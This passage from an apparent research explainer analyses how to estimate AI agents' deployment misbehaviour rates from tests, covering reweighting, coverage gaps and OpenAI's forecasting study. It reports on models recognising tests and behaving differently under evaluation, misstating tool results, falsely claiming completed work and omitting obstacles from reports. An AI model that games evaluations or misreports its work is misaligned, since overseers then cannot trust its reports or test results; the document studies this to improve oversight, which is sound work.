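Suppose the invented mix moves as before, while a better model cuts the unattended agent's rate from 2% to 1.2%.

| Deployment context (invented) | Change in share (points) | Average rate | Mix part (points) | Average share | Change in rate (points) | Rate part (points) |
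|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −40 | 0.1% | −0.040 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised agent | +26 | 0.5% | +0.130 | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| Unattended agent | +14 | 1.6% | +0.224 | 8% | −0.8 | −0.064 |
| All use | | | **+0.314** | | | **−0.064** |

The overall rate R still rises from 0.155% to 0.405%, even though the new model is safer in one context and no worse in the others.

Kitagawa's use of averages is a choice. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), which diagnoses why predictive models get worse over time, instead changes the mix first and the rates second. In the example, that order gives +0.370 points from the mix and −0.120 from the rates, while the reverse order gives +0.258 from the mix and −0.008 from the rates. Kitagawa's figures are halfway between the two. The −0.120 is the right figure for how much the better model helps people under the new mix, because R would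 have been 0.525% under that mix with the old model.

None of these versions identifies causes. If people started leaving their agents unattended because the model got better, the update also caused some of the mix part.

### Features that the context label hides

A context's failure rate can change when the mix of situations within it changes, even if the rate in each situation stays the same. Suppose the supervised agent fails on 0.2% of tasks when its user makes most of the decisions and on 1.4% when the user delegates nearly everything. If a quarter of the test tasks are high-delegation, the measured rate is 0.5%. If half of the deployment tasks are, the real rate is 0.8%, and R under the new mix is 0.63% instead of 0.525%. This change looks like concept shift if the data record only "supervised agent", but like covariate shift if they also record the degree of delegation. The risk is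 realistic because Claude Code users delegate more than chat users, even when they ask for the same kind of output.

A label such as "unattended coding" can also hide the length of a run, because it covers both ten-minute and ten-hour runs. After incidents with a long-running model led OpenAI to pause internal use, the company concluded that evaluations should match both the distribution and the length of real runs.

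Even a request's wording can matter a great deal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 309 harmful requests and had a language model reword each one 25 times, without trying to trick the models under test. They estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version by reweighting samples from altered, more harmful models, much as ALE does.

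Rewording a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance, approximately, of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When it was asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28%. This was the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, and an estimate as low as 1 in 8 million is bound to be rough. Still, a test that used only the original wording would have missed the problem.

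Sensitivity to wording doesn't in itself invalidate reweighting, because p(c) is an average over all the wordings in a context. Angell and colleagues also split their reworded requests at random and found that estimates from 30% of them reliably predicted worst-case risk in the other 70%. But a random split gives both parts the same mix of wordings, while the mix in a handwritten test may not match real use. If 1% of real requests used a wording with a 28% failure rate and the test included none of them, the test would miss 0.28 percentage points of misbehaviour, nearly three times the chat rate in the invented example. The experiments covered single replies from fairly small open-weight models that don't reason before answering, so the effect on current agents could be larger or smaller.

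### Updates to models and their instructions

A new model can change p(c) suddenly. GPT-5.2 misstated or invented tool results in about 65 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in about 207. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from the period when GPT-5.2 was in use, the rate was about 198. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come from the model rather than from a change in what people asked.

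Encouragement of emotional dependence rose from about 13 to 32 per 100,000, but the rate was only about 11 per 100,000 when GPT-5.4 continued the older conversations. Either people had started having different conversations, or the replays differed from the real product in a way that affected the rate.

To separate these explanations, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in deployment, so any remaining gap had to come from the conditions of the replay. This gap accounted for most of the largest forecasting errors. p(c) in a test can therefore differ from p(c) in deployment even when all the prompts come from real use, for example because the tools respond differently.

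Rates also change while the model's name stays the same. For the typical behaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation during a single model's time in ChatGPT than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. They caution that OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation) and made other adjustments during these periods. The mix of conversations was probably changing too, so the variation is an upper limit on how much p(c) drifted. Recording the model version and system prompt with every test trial would at least show which results are out of date.

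An update may also change some behaviours but not others. The AI commentator Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card for the two models, which reports that they performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when describing their work. A developer could perhaps reuse GPT-6 Astra's rate for destructive actions, but not its rate for misleading reports.

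Users adapt as well. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that introducing a predictive model into a decision process can itself cause concept shift, even if the people it is used on stay the same. Agents could have a similar effect. A user whose agent has done well for months may start to give it vaguer instructions, and the agent could then fail more often in a context that looks unchanged in the logs.

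### Models can tell tests from use

Whether a situation is a test is also one of its features, and models are good at detecting it. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each was a test or real traffic. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from each traditional test as tests, and 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios designed to provoke scheming.

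If "looks like a test" were part of the definition of a context, the two samples would hardly overlap. In 10,000 trials from a test with the lowest detection rate, 98.9%, about 110 would look like real use, and these would have to represent nearly 95% of deployment. Each would have a weight of about 86, and the effective sample size would be only about 120. With a 100% detection rate, no trials would look like real use, so no weights could make the test match deployment. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined when the two samples don't cover the same situations, so the developer also could not say how far the rates differ.

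This is too pessimistic if models behave the same way whether or not a situation looks like a test. The detector relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, which may have no bearing on whether an agent deletes the wrong data. A model that can identify a test when asked may also not think about it while working. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts. Given a randomly chosen test transcript and a randomly chosen real one, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model from each of the three large companies did best. The paper treats these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted.

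The evidence is mixed on whether this knowledge changes how models behave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though the model still did at least as well as its predecessors. Tests of Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have underestimated how often it misbehaves. Other models may hardly react. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only 5 of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%.

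OpenAI found the opposite bias in its coding agents. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a test and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). A developer who used the test results as p(c) would have overestimated misbehaviour for every model, and no single correction would have worked for all six.

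The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have affected their success more than whether they recognised it as a test. In attempts where the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, Infobae reports. Where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. These attempts could have differed in other ways, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, while telling it the right purpose substantially raised its success rate and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it.

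The test cases only roughly matched real ones, so some of the gap could come from the test cases being harder. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models. But a risk estimate needs the rate itself, which a correct ranking doesn't provide.

Reading a model's reasoning reveals only some of its awareness of being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, compares how often the model mentions being tested in safety tests and in deployment traffic. A much higher rate in the tests is a useful warning, but the report notes that the model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished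 tests from real conversations, although at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. The strength of the internal signal was also a poor predictor of which answers would mention a test.

Replaying real conversations removes many of the cues that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed ChatGPT conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that a situation is artificial. For some dangers there may be no real conversations to replay. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however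 realistic the setting.

### When the approximation is good enough

Covariate shift is a reasonable assumption over a few weeks for one model version with a fixed system prompt, if the contexts distinguish levels of delegation and the trials faithfully replay real use. The assumption is poor when the period spans a model release, or when the agentic rates come from handwritten scenarios that the model can distinguish from real use.

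The most direct check is to review a random sample of deployed runs in each context and compare their failure rate with the tested rate for the same context. The developer should use the same grader for both, since stricter grading of the deployed runs could be mistaken for concept shift. Comparing only the overall rates isn't enough, because errors in the rates for different contexts can cancel out. In the invented example, R would still be 0.525% under the new mix if the chat rate were 0.4% instead of 0.1% and the unattended rate were 1% instead of 2%.

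If the unattended rate had doubled from 2% to 4%, 1,000 test runs and 1,000 deployed runs would probably be enough to detect the change, since the expected difference is about 2.6 standard errors. The 100 unattended trials in the earlier example would be far too few, however many deployed runs the developer reviewed. To detect a doubling of the chat rate from 0.1% to 0.2% with the same confidence, the developer would need about 20,000 conversations from each source. For behaviour as rare as GPT-5.4's severity 3 actions in coding, at about 10 per 100,000 turns, detecting a doubling would take about 200,000 turns from each source, which is practical only with an automated grader.

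When the two rates differ, the developer can rerun the original tests on the current model and system prompt to help find out why. If the test rate has also changed, an update is the likely cause. If it hasn't, the developer should look for a hidden feature or for signs that the model recognises the tests. Splitting the context by delegation, run length or wording may expose a hidden feature, but with enough splits some group will look worse by chance. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* limits this by having an expert decide beforehand the smallest group and the smallest change that matter.

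## When does reweighting break down because the tests never covered the new uses?

Reweighting can count a trial fifteen times, but it can't replace a trial that nobody ran. It needs overlap, the condition that every context occurring in deployment also occurs in the tests. Statisticians also call this common support or positivity. In symbols,

$$t(c)>0\quad\text{whenever}\quad q(c)>0$$

Reweighting requires the tests to include every context in which people use the model. If one of those contexts has no trials, its weight is q(c) divided by zero, which is undefined. The tests may also include contexts that never occur in real use, because those trials get a weight of zero.

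Suppose a fourth context joins the invented example: an unattended agent with live credentials, meaning working passwords or keys to real accounts. It takes 5% of use and has no trials. The other three contexts share the remaining 95% in the same proportions as in the new mix, so their combined rate is still 0.525%. Writing p₄ for the unknown rate of the fourth context, the overall rate is

$$R=0.95\times 0.525\%+0.05\,p_4\approx 0.50\%+0.05\,p_4$$

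More chat trials would make the estimated misbehavior rate for chat more precise but would not help estimate p₄, the rate with live credentials. A model that never misbehaves with live credentials and one that always does could produce identical results in the other three contexts, however many trials are run.

### Worst-case bounds

A rate must be between 0% and 100%, so R is between 0.50% and 5.50%. Limits like these are named after the economist Charles Manski, who published them in 1990. His *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the same situation in policy research, where an experiment that covers a known fraction of a population only narrows the range for the whole population.

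Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the total in a similar way when they estimate how well a new decision rule would perform using data from an old one. Reweighting estimates the part with overlap, and bounds cover the rest. With u for the uncovered share and R_cov for the rate across the covered contexts,

$$(1-u)\,R_{\text{cov}}\;\le\;R\;\le\;(1-u)\,R_{\text{cov}}+u$$

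The distance between the two limits is u, however many trials the developer has run. The upper limit assumes that the product misbehaves on every run. Few people would believe that of a product on sale, but the tests can't rule it out. Calculating the limits also requires a maximum value for each outcome. A developer estimating the average cost of misbehaviour, rather than its frequency, would have to set a maximum cost for a single run. For an agent with access to a bank account, that maximum might be the balance.

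A weighted estimate can hide all of this. A program that loops over the test trials skips the fourth context, agents with live credentials, because no trial belongs to it. The ordinary weighted estimate then averages 0.50%, as if these agents never failed. The self-normalised estimate is 0.525%, as if they failed at the average rate of the other contexts. With the 10,000 trials from the earlier example, the standard error is still about 0.2 percentage points and the effective sample size is still 2,570. If agents with live credentials failed 20% of the time, R would be about 1.5%, more than four standard errors above either estimate.

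The weights average 0.95 over the test trials instead of 1, which is a clue that coverage is incomplete. The average equals the share of deployed use that the tests covered. Normalising the weights sets their average to 1 and removes this clue, so a developer should report the uncovered share next to every weighted estimate.

### Missing by chance or impossible to test

Some contexts are missing from a test by chance. If a developer draws 300 tasks at random from usage logs, a context that makes up 1% of use has about a 5% chance of not appearing at all. With 1,000 tasks, the chance is less than 0.01%, so a larger sample solves this problem.

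Other contexts could not have appeared in the tests. ChatGPT Work came out in July 2026, so a test built from June's traffic contains no tasks from it, however large the sample. A company's rules can also exclude contexts, for instance by forbidding testers to give agents live credentials. Such a rule may be sensible, since Khan and colleagues point out that guaranteeing overlap means trying every action at least occasionally, which can be unethical or too expensive when some actions are harmful.

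*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes these two problems in epidemiology and shows that the data may look the same in both cases. In its example, one group in a sample contains 15 people, all of whom received a treatment. Perhaps nobody in that group can go untreated, or perhaps 1% go untreated, in which case a sample of 15 would still contain only treated people about 86% of the time. Only background knowledge can settle which is true, and for an AI developer that would include product release dates and the rules its testers follow.

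Collecting more data of the same kind works only for gaps that arose by chance, while bounding the estimate or restricting the claim works for both kinds of gap.

A context can also be so rare that it is effectively missing. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* initially asked what would happen if all New Zealanders who don't attend religious services began attending. Only about 2–3% of non-attenders start going monthly in a given year, and the study concluded that its data were insufficient to answer the question, despite six waves of surveys and 62 background variables. A developer whose only runs with live credentials come from a few enthusiasts has a similar problem, because the enthusiasts may set up their agents differently from later users.

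### More features make overlap less plausible

Recording delegation, run length and wording helps to keep the misbehaviour rate constant within each context, but it also divides the same trials among more contexts. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, analyse this trade-off in comparisons of treated and untreated people. Recording more features makes it more plausible that people with the same features are comparable, but less plausible that both groups contain every kind of person.

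Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million combinations, and 10,000 trials cover less than 1% of them. Real use may be concentrated in far fewer combinations, but reweighting can still leave a small effective sample size. Suppose each feature is present in 50% of test trials and 60% of deployed tasks, independently of the others. A trial's weight is then multiplied by 1.2 for each feature it has and by 0.8 for each one it lacks. The average square of these factors is 1.04, so with k features the average squared weight is 1.04 to the power k. Although each feature's frequency changes by only ten percentage points, dividing 10,000 trials by the average squared weight gives an effective sample size of about 6,800 with 10 features and about 200 with 100.

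D'Amour and colleagues prove a more general limit under what they call strict overlap, which keeps the weights from becoming extremely large or small. If all weights lie between 1/9 and 9 and the features are uncorrelated, the average difference between tests and deployment can be at most

$$\frac{2.67}{\sqrt{k}}$$

standard deviations per feature. That is 0.84 for 10 features, 0.27 for 100 and 0.08 for 1,000. With many features, the tests therefore have to resemble deployment closely on most of them before reweighting can correct the remaining differences. The limit is looser when features are strongly correlated, as tools and permissions often are.

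D'Amour and colleagues also show that the more accurately a classifier can tell two samples apart, the less the samples can overlap. At the detection rates that Williams and colleagues measured, GPT-5.2 would correctly classify about 97% of an equal mixture of traditional test runs and real conversations. By D'Amour and colleagues' inequality, at most about a third of that mixture could then have weights between 1/9 and 9, if the weights used everything in the transcripts. Researchers sometimes trim their data by dropping cases with extreme weights. Trimming to that range would discard at least about two-thirds of the mixture and leave an estimate for an unusual subset of use.

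The tests and the new uses need to overlap only on features that affect the outcome, so the developer can leave out prompt formatting, for example, if it makes no difference. But the estimate may be wrong if the developer leaves out a feature that matters. In the example, merging agents with live credentials into the ordinary "unattended" context would appear to restore overlap. The weighted estimate would then be 0.60%, which is correct only if live credentials make no difference to the failure rate.

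### Weights can multiply over a long run

A run consists of a starting context followed by actions and responses, such as tool results or messages from the user. If actions or responses have different probabilities in deployment than in the tests, every step changes the run's weight. Write aₖ for the agent's action at step k, oₖ for the response and hₖ for everything that happened before the action. The weight of a run with n steps is

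$$w_{\text{run}}=\frac{q(c)}{t(c)}\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{dep}}(a_k\mid h_k)}{P_{\text{test}}(a_k\mid h_k)}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{dep}}(o_k\mid h_k,a_k)}{P_{\text{test}}(o_k\mid h_k,a_k)}$$

The first fraction is the ordinary importance weight. In each later pair, one fraction compares how likely the agent's action was in deployment and in the tests, and the other does the same for the response to that action.

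A run's weight is the product of the factors for its steps, so small differences between the tests and deployment compound over long runs. If each factor is 0.7764 or 1.2236 with equal probability, independently of the other steps, its average square is 1.05. After 100 steps, the average squared weight of a run is 1.05 to the power 100, or about 130, so 10,000 runs have an effective sample size of only about 76. After 200 steps, the average squared weight is about 17,000, and the effective sample size is less than one. This happens even though every kind of step in deployment also occurs in the tests, because hardly any tested run resembles a deployed run from beginning to end.

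Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) proved in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, under mild conditions, the variance of this kind of estimate grows exponentially with the length of the run. *The Replay Gap* (2026) reports the same problem when a language model agent switches from one model to another partway through a task. After an early upgrade, the new model's actions differed from the logged ones almost immediately, so 50 steps were enough to make the weights useless. Lack of overlap is a more basic problem. An agent's actions can be any text, and the old model would almost never have written most of what the new one writes.

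None of this happens if only the mix of starting tasks changes. When the same model works under the same instructions, and its tools and users respond as they did in the tests, every factor after the first equals 1. The weight of the whole run is then q(c)/t(c), regardless of its length. The invented example assumes this, so an unattended run with a weight of 15 keeps that weight at every step.

Some of the factors can also cancel without the others. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the response factors cancel if the model changes but the tools and users respond as before. The action factors still remain in that case. If the model stays the same but users interrupt it less often, the action factors cancel and the response factors remain. A developer can avoid the action factors by running the new model on the sampled tasks instead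 of reweighting the old model's runs.

To estimate a rate per action, the developer could weight each action by how often its immediate situation arises in deployment compared with the tests, ignoring how the agent got there. Liu and colleagues show that this can make the variance grow with roughly the square of the run's length instead of exponentially. But in one of their two-step examples, the variance was higher with this method (0.32) than with weights for the whole run (0.23). The description of the situation also has to include everything that affects what happens next. For example, a command to delete a folder may look routine if the description omits that the agent misunderstood the request 80 steps earlier.

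### New trials

The most direct response to a missing context is to test it, and a modest number of trials can greatly narrow the range for R. If an agent has a misbehaviour rate p, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit on p of about 3/n. After 150 clean trials with live credentials, the limit is 2%. Since this context makes up 5% of use, it contributes at most 0.1 percentage points to R. If the rates in the other contexts are exactly right, the range for R shrinks from 0.50–5.50% to 0.50–0.60%.

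If agents with live credentials make up a share u of use, the developer needs about 3u/b clean trials of them to keep their contribution below b. If they grew to 20% of use, the same 0.1-point limit would require 600 clean trials. In the example, after the first 150 clean trials of these agents, ordinary unattended agents, with only 100 trials, would be a larger source of uncertainty, so the developer should probably test those next.

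If the true failure rate were 0.5%, the same as for supervised agents, 150 trials would produce no failures only about 47% of the time. One failure would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 3.1% and the contribution to about 0.16 points, which is still far below 5 points. The developer should decide on the number of trials beforehand, because someone who starts again after each failure will eventually get 150 clean trials in a row, even from an agent that fails 2% of the time.

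*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for setting an upper limit on the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure. The developer can check the limit after every run and stop once it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee. On the coding sessions in SWE-chat, the limits were tighter than those from the standard Good–Turing method, even when the standard method made no correction for repeated checks. The method also extends to tests whose mix of tasks is known but differs from the mix in deployment. However, the guarantee assumes a fixed deployment mix, so it doesn't cover a tool that comes out a month later.

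Good–Turing estimation could also help estimate how much use falls in contexts that nobody has listed. It takes the share of observations so far that are the only one of their kind as the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If 120 of 10,000 randomly sampled tasks are each the only example of their context, about 1.2% of further tasks should fall in contexts missing from the sample, as long as usage stays the same.

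Public tests are unlikely to fill the gaps. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) compared agent tests on eight dimensions and found that together they do too little to test operational constraints, social context and the severity of consequences. Live credentials matter mainly because they can make the consequences more severe. Trials with fake credentials in a simulated company would help only if the agent behaves as it would with real ones.

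### Extrapolating from similar contexts

Without trials, the developer can narrow the range by making assumptions. Stronger assumptions give stronger but less believable conclusions, a tradeoff Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." In the example, the obvious comparison is the ordinary unattended agent, which has a 2% failure rate.

| What the developer assumes or does about agents with live credentials | Their misbehaviour rate | Overall rate R |
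|---|---|---|
| Assumes nothing | 0–100% | 0.50–5.50% |
| Assumes they fail at least as often as ordinary unattended agents | 2–100% | 0.60–5.50% |
| Assumes their rate is within 3 points of the ordinary agents' rate | 0–5% | 0.50–0.75% |
| Makes both assumptions | 2–5% | 0.60–0.75% |
| Assumes their rate is the same | 2% | 0.60% |
| Runs 150 representative trials without a failure | 0–2%, at 95% confidence | 0.50–0.60% |

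The second row is a monotonicity assumption. Manski uses similar assumptions for drug doses, where medical researchers often expect both benefits and side effects to increase with the dose. Trials of a low and a high dose can then bound the results at a dose in between. If misbehaviour increased with access, tests of agents with less and more access could likewise bound the rate for an agent in between. But it doesn't always, because an agent without the right credentials might look for a way around the restriction, which it wouldn't need to do if it had them.

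The third row is based on the assumption that similar contexts have similar rates. Khan and colleagues measure the distance between cases and set a limit, L, on how much the expected outcome can change per unit of distance. Each covered case then limits the possible expected outcomes in nearby uncovered cases. Trying several values of L shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption. If the permitted difference in the example were 6 points instead of 3, the top of the range would rise from 0.75% to 0.90%.

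The data can't show that L is large enough in the uncovered region, and behaviour may change sharply when permissions change. In the bank-transfer experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, giving Llama 3.1 70B a tool raised its rate of rule-breaking on plain requests from zero to 63%. Anyone who assumed that adding a tool would change the rate by only a few points would have greatly underestimated the effect.

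A statistical model can also fill a gap by combining what the tests show about each feature separately. Suppose supervised agents fail 0.5% of the time without live credentials and 1% of the time with them, so credentials roughly double the odds of failure. If credentials have the same effect on unattended agents, p₄ is about 3.9% and R is about 0.70%. This assumes supervision and credentials don't interact. If supervisors caught most of the mistakes involving credentials, the failure rate for unattended agents with credentials could be much higher.

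More flexible models don't remove the need for such assumptions. Zivich and colleagues applied a random forest, a common machine learning method, to their example with the missing group. When each final group in the model had to contain at least ten people, the estimates resembled those from a simple model without interactions. With a minimum of five, the model could estimate a probability of zero for the missing group, which again caused division by zero.

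### Restricting the claim or the product

A developer can also report the 0.525% only for the 95% of use that the tests covered. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) compares this with automated driving, where developers specify the roads, weather and traffic in which they have evaluated a vehicle. It argues that these conditions are part of the claim.

A safety claim limited to tested uses is accurate, but agents with live credentials still carry an unknown risk. Manski criticises researchers who can't answer a policy question and replace it with one they can. A developer would be doing the same if it reported only on tested uses while people kept using the product in untested ones. It is better to restrict the product as well, for example by preventing unattended agents from using live credentials until someone has tested that use. A developer can do this in its own application,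 but it has much less control over what other companies build on its API, and almost none over how people use open-weight models.

An evaluator can also refuse to certify a product when too much of its use is uncovered. Suppose R must be below 1%. In the example, the worst case meets this limit only if the uncovered share is below about 0.48%:

$$u\le\frac{1\%-0.525\%}{100\%-0.525\%}\approx 0.48\%$$

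With an uncovered share of 5%, no number of trials in the other contexts would justify a certificate without further assumptions.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal procedure for systems that answer some questions automatically and pass the rest on. The procedure either certifies that the system will answer at least a given share of questions while keeping the share of wrong answers below a limit, or refuses to certify it. The paper uses "coverage" to mean the share of questions answered, not the share tested. Its main results assume overlap.

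Such a procedure may very often refuse to issue a certificate. In 1,024 simulated settings, it issued 583 certificates when it had the exact weights, but only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was false. It also refused when the researchers moved from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to NewsQA, a set about news stories. Liu and colleagues prove that when only an upper limit on the weights is known, some safe systems can be impossible to certify with any amount of data. Their practical version therefore requires the operator to define groups of questions in advance, with a constant weight within each group. Deployment contexts could serve as these groups.

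A developer could combine this approach with a rule that sends every task from an untested context to a person. In the example, the agents could then handle at most 95% of tasks. If the developer had promised customers that agents would handle 97%, at least 2% of all tasks would have to run in the untested context.

### Releasing in stages

The developer could instead give live credentials to a small, random group of users first. Suppose this first stage covers a tenth of the planned use, or 0.5% of all tasks, and the remaining tasks follow the tested mix. The worst-case range for R is then 0.52–1.02%. These runs also provide evidence from real accounts, which a simulated test can't. If the first 1,500 runs show no misbehaviour, the misbehaviour rate is below about 0.2% at 95% confidence, and expanding to the planned 5% of tasks would add at most 0.01 percentage points to R.

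Manski recommends a similar approach, called adaptive diversification, for choosing between two treatments when nobody knows which is better. The planner gives each treatment to part of the population and adjusts the shares as results come in. One way to choose the shares is to minimise the maximum regret, meaning the largest possible loss compared with the best choice. If M(A) is the most by which treatment A could be better and M(B) the most by which B could be better, the share for B is

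$$\frac{M(B)}{M(A)+M(B)}$$

If granting live credentials could make the average user better off by at most 1 unit or worse off by at most 9, the developer would grant them to 10% of users and withhold them from the rest.

The calculation assumes that later users would have the same results as earlier ones, which is more plausible if the developer chooses the first group at random than if it accepts volunteers. It also assumes that any harm stays with the users in that group. An agent that wipes its owner's files may meet this condition, but one that spreads malware through a shared network does not. When harm can spread, a small first stage leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong but doesn't limit the resulting damage.

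## How well have forecasts built on earlier use held up?

OpenAI's deployment simulation has come closest to testing whether misbehaviour rates from one period of use carry over to the next. It was good at forecasting which behaviours would become much more or less common in ChatGPT, but overall it was no more accurate than assuming that each new model would misbehave as often as the last. Changes in what people asked caused fairly small errors, but the study compared successive months of chat, so it is weak evidence about a move from chat to agents.

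### How OpenAI made and checked the forecasts

Williams and colleagues take a random sample of users' messages to the current model and have the new model write the next replies. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track, and the researchers add any important ones to the list of tracked behaviours. They then finalize the grading model's instructions. The forecast for each behaviour is the share of replies that the grader flags. After release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the observed rates with the forecasts.

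Each simulation produces only one reply, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest split evenly among GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations by OpenAI's staff, and Codex, API and enterprise traffic, so the sample contains little of the use that is moving toward agents.

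The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after people had begun using the model but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The researchers made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

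### How accurate were they?

For a forecast f and a real rate r, the study measures error as

$$E=\max\left(\frac{f}{r},\frac{r}{f}\right)$$

OpenAI reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold across the three models. By this measure, a forecast of either 5 or 20 per 100,000 is off twofold if the real rate is 10. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

A strong correlation like that one is expected even from a crude forecast, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

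| Behaviour (rates per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Forecast error | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 | 1.04-fold | 3.2-fold |
| False claims of completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 | 1.1-fold | 1.01-fold |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 | 1.4-fold | 1.01-fold |
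| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 | 1.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 | 2.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 | 3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | 21-fold | 3.2-fold |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, which would have been a valuable warning before release. It also forecast a large fall in calculator hacking, but the rate tripled. Assuming no change gave a largest error of only about fivefold, for extremist content.

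For the formal comparison, the researchers used a score that measures how surprising the real count is under each forecast:

$$L(f)=-\frac{K\ln f+(N-K)\ln(1-f)}{N}$$

where K is the number of flagged replies among N. Lower is better. The simulation had a lower score than the no-change assumption for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Errors on common behaviours count for more in this score, so a few of them largely decided the result. The simulation's big loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled its big win on tool results, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have nearly tied.

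The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those based on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, which covers only disallowed content. To turn test scores into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models, which is a weak basis for prediction. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test for non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation's forecast was 12.

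The simulation scored better in six of the nine categories, down from eight before Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmation of their hypothesis. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, didn't score significantly better than either alternative.

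### Predicting large changes

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about whether any behaviour is about to become much more common than about exact rates. Across the three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). With the other tracked behaviours included, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

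Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where none of the models failed the test, so it predicted no change. Counting these as misses is fair, because a test with no failures can't register an improvement. But the gap between the two methods is narrower in the other ten cases, where Challenging Prompts was right seven times and the simulation nine. Where rates changed by less than 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9, both close to chance.

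For GPT-5.4, the simulation was also closer than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed at least 1.5-fold. That comparison is biased towards the simulation, because the researchers used the outcomes to select behaviours for which the no-change assumption was wrong by at least that much. The simulation was closer for only 3 of the 9 behaviours that changed less, and nobody knows before a release which group a behaviour will fall into.

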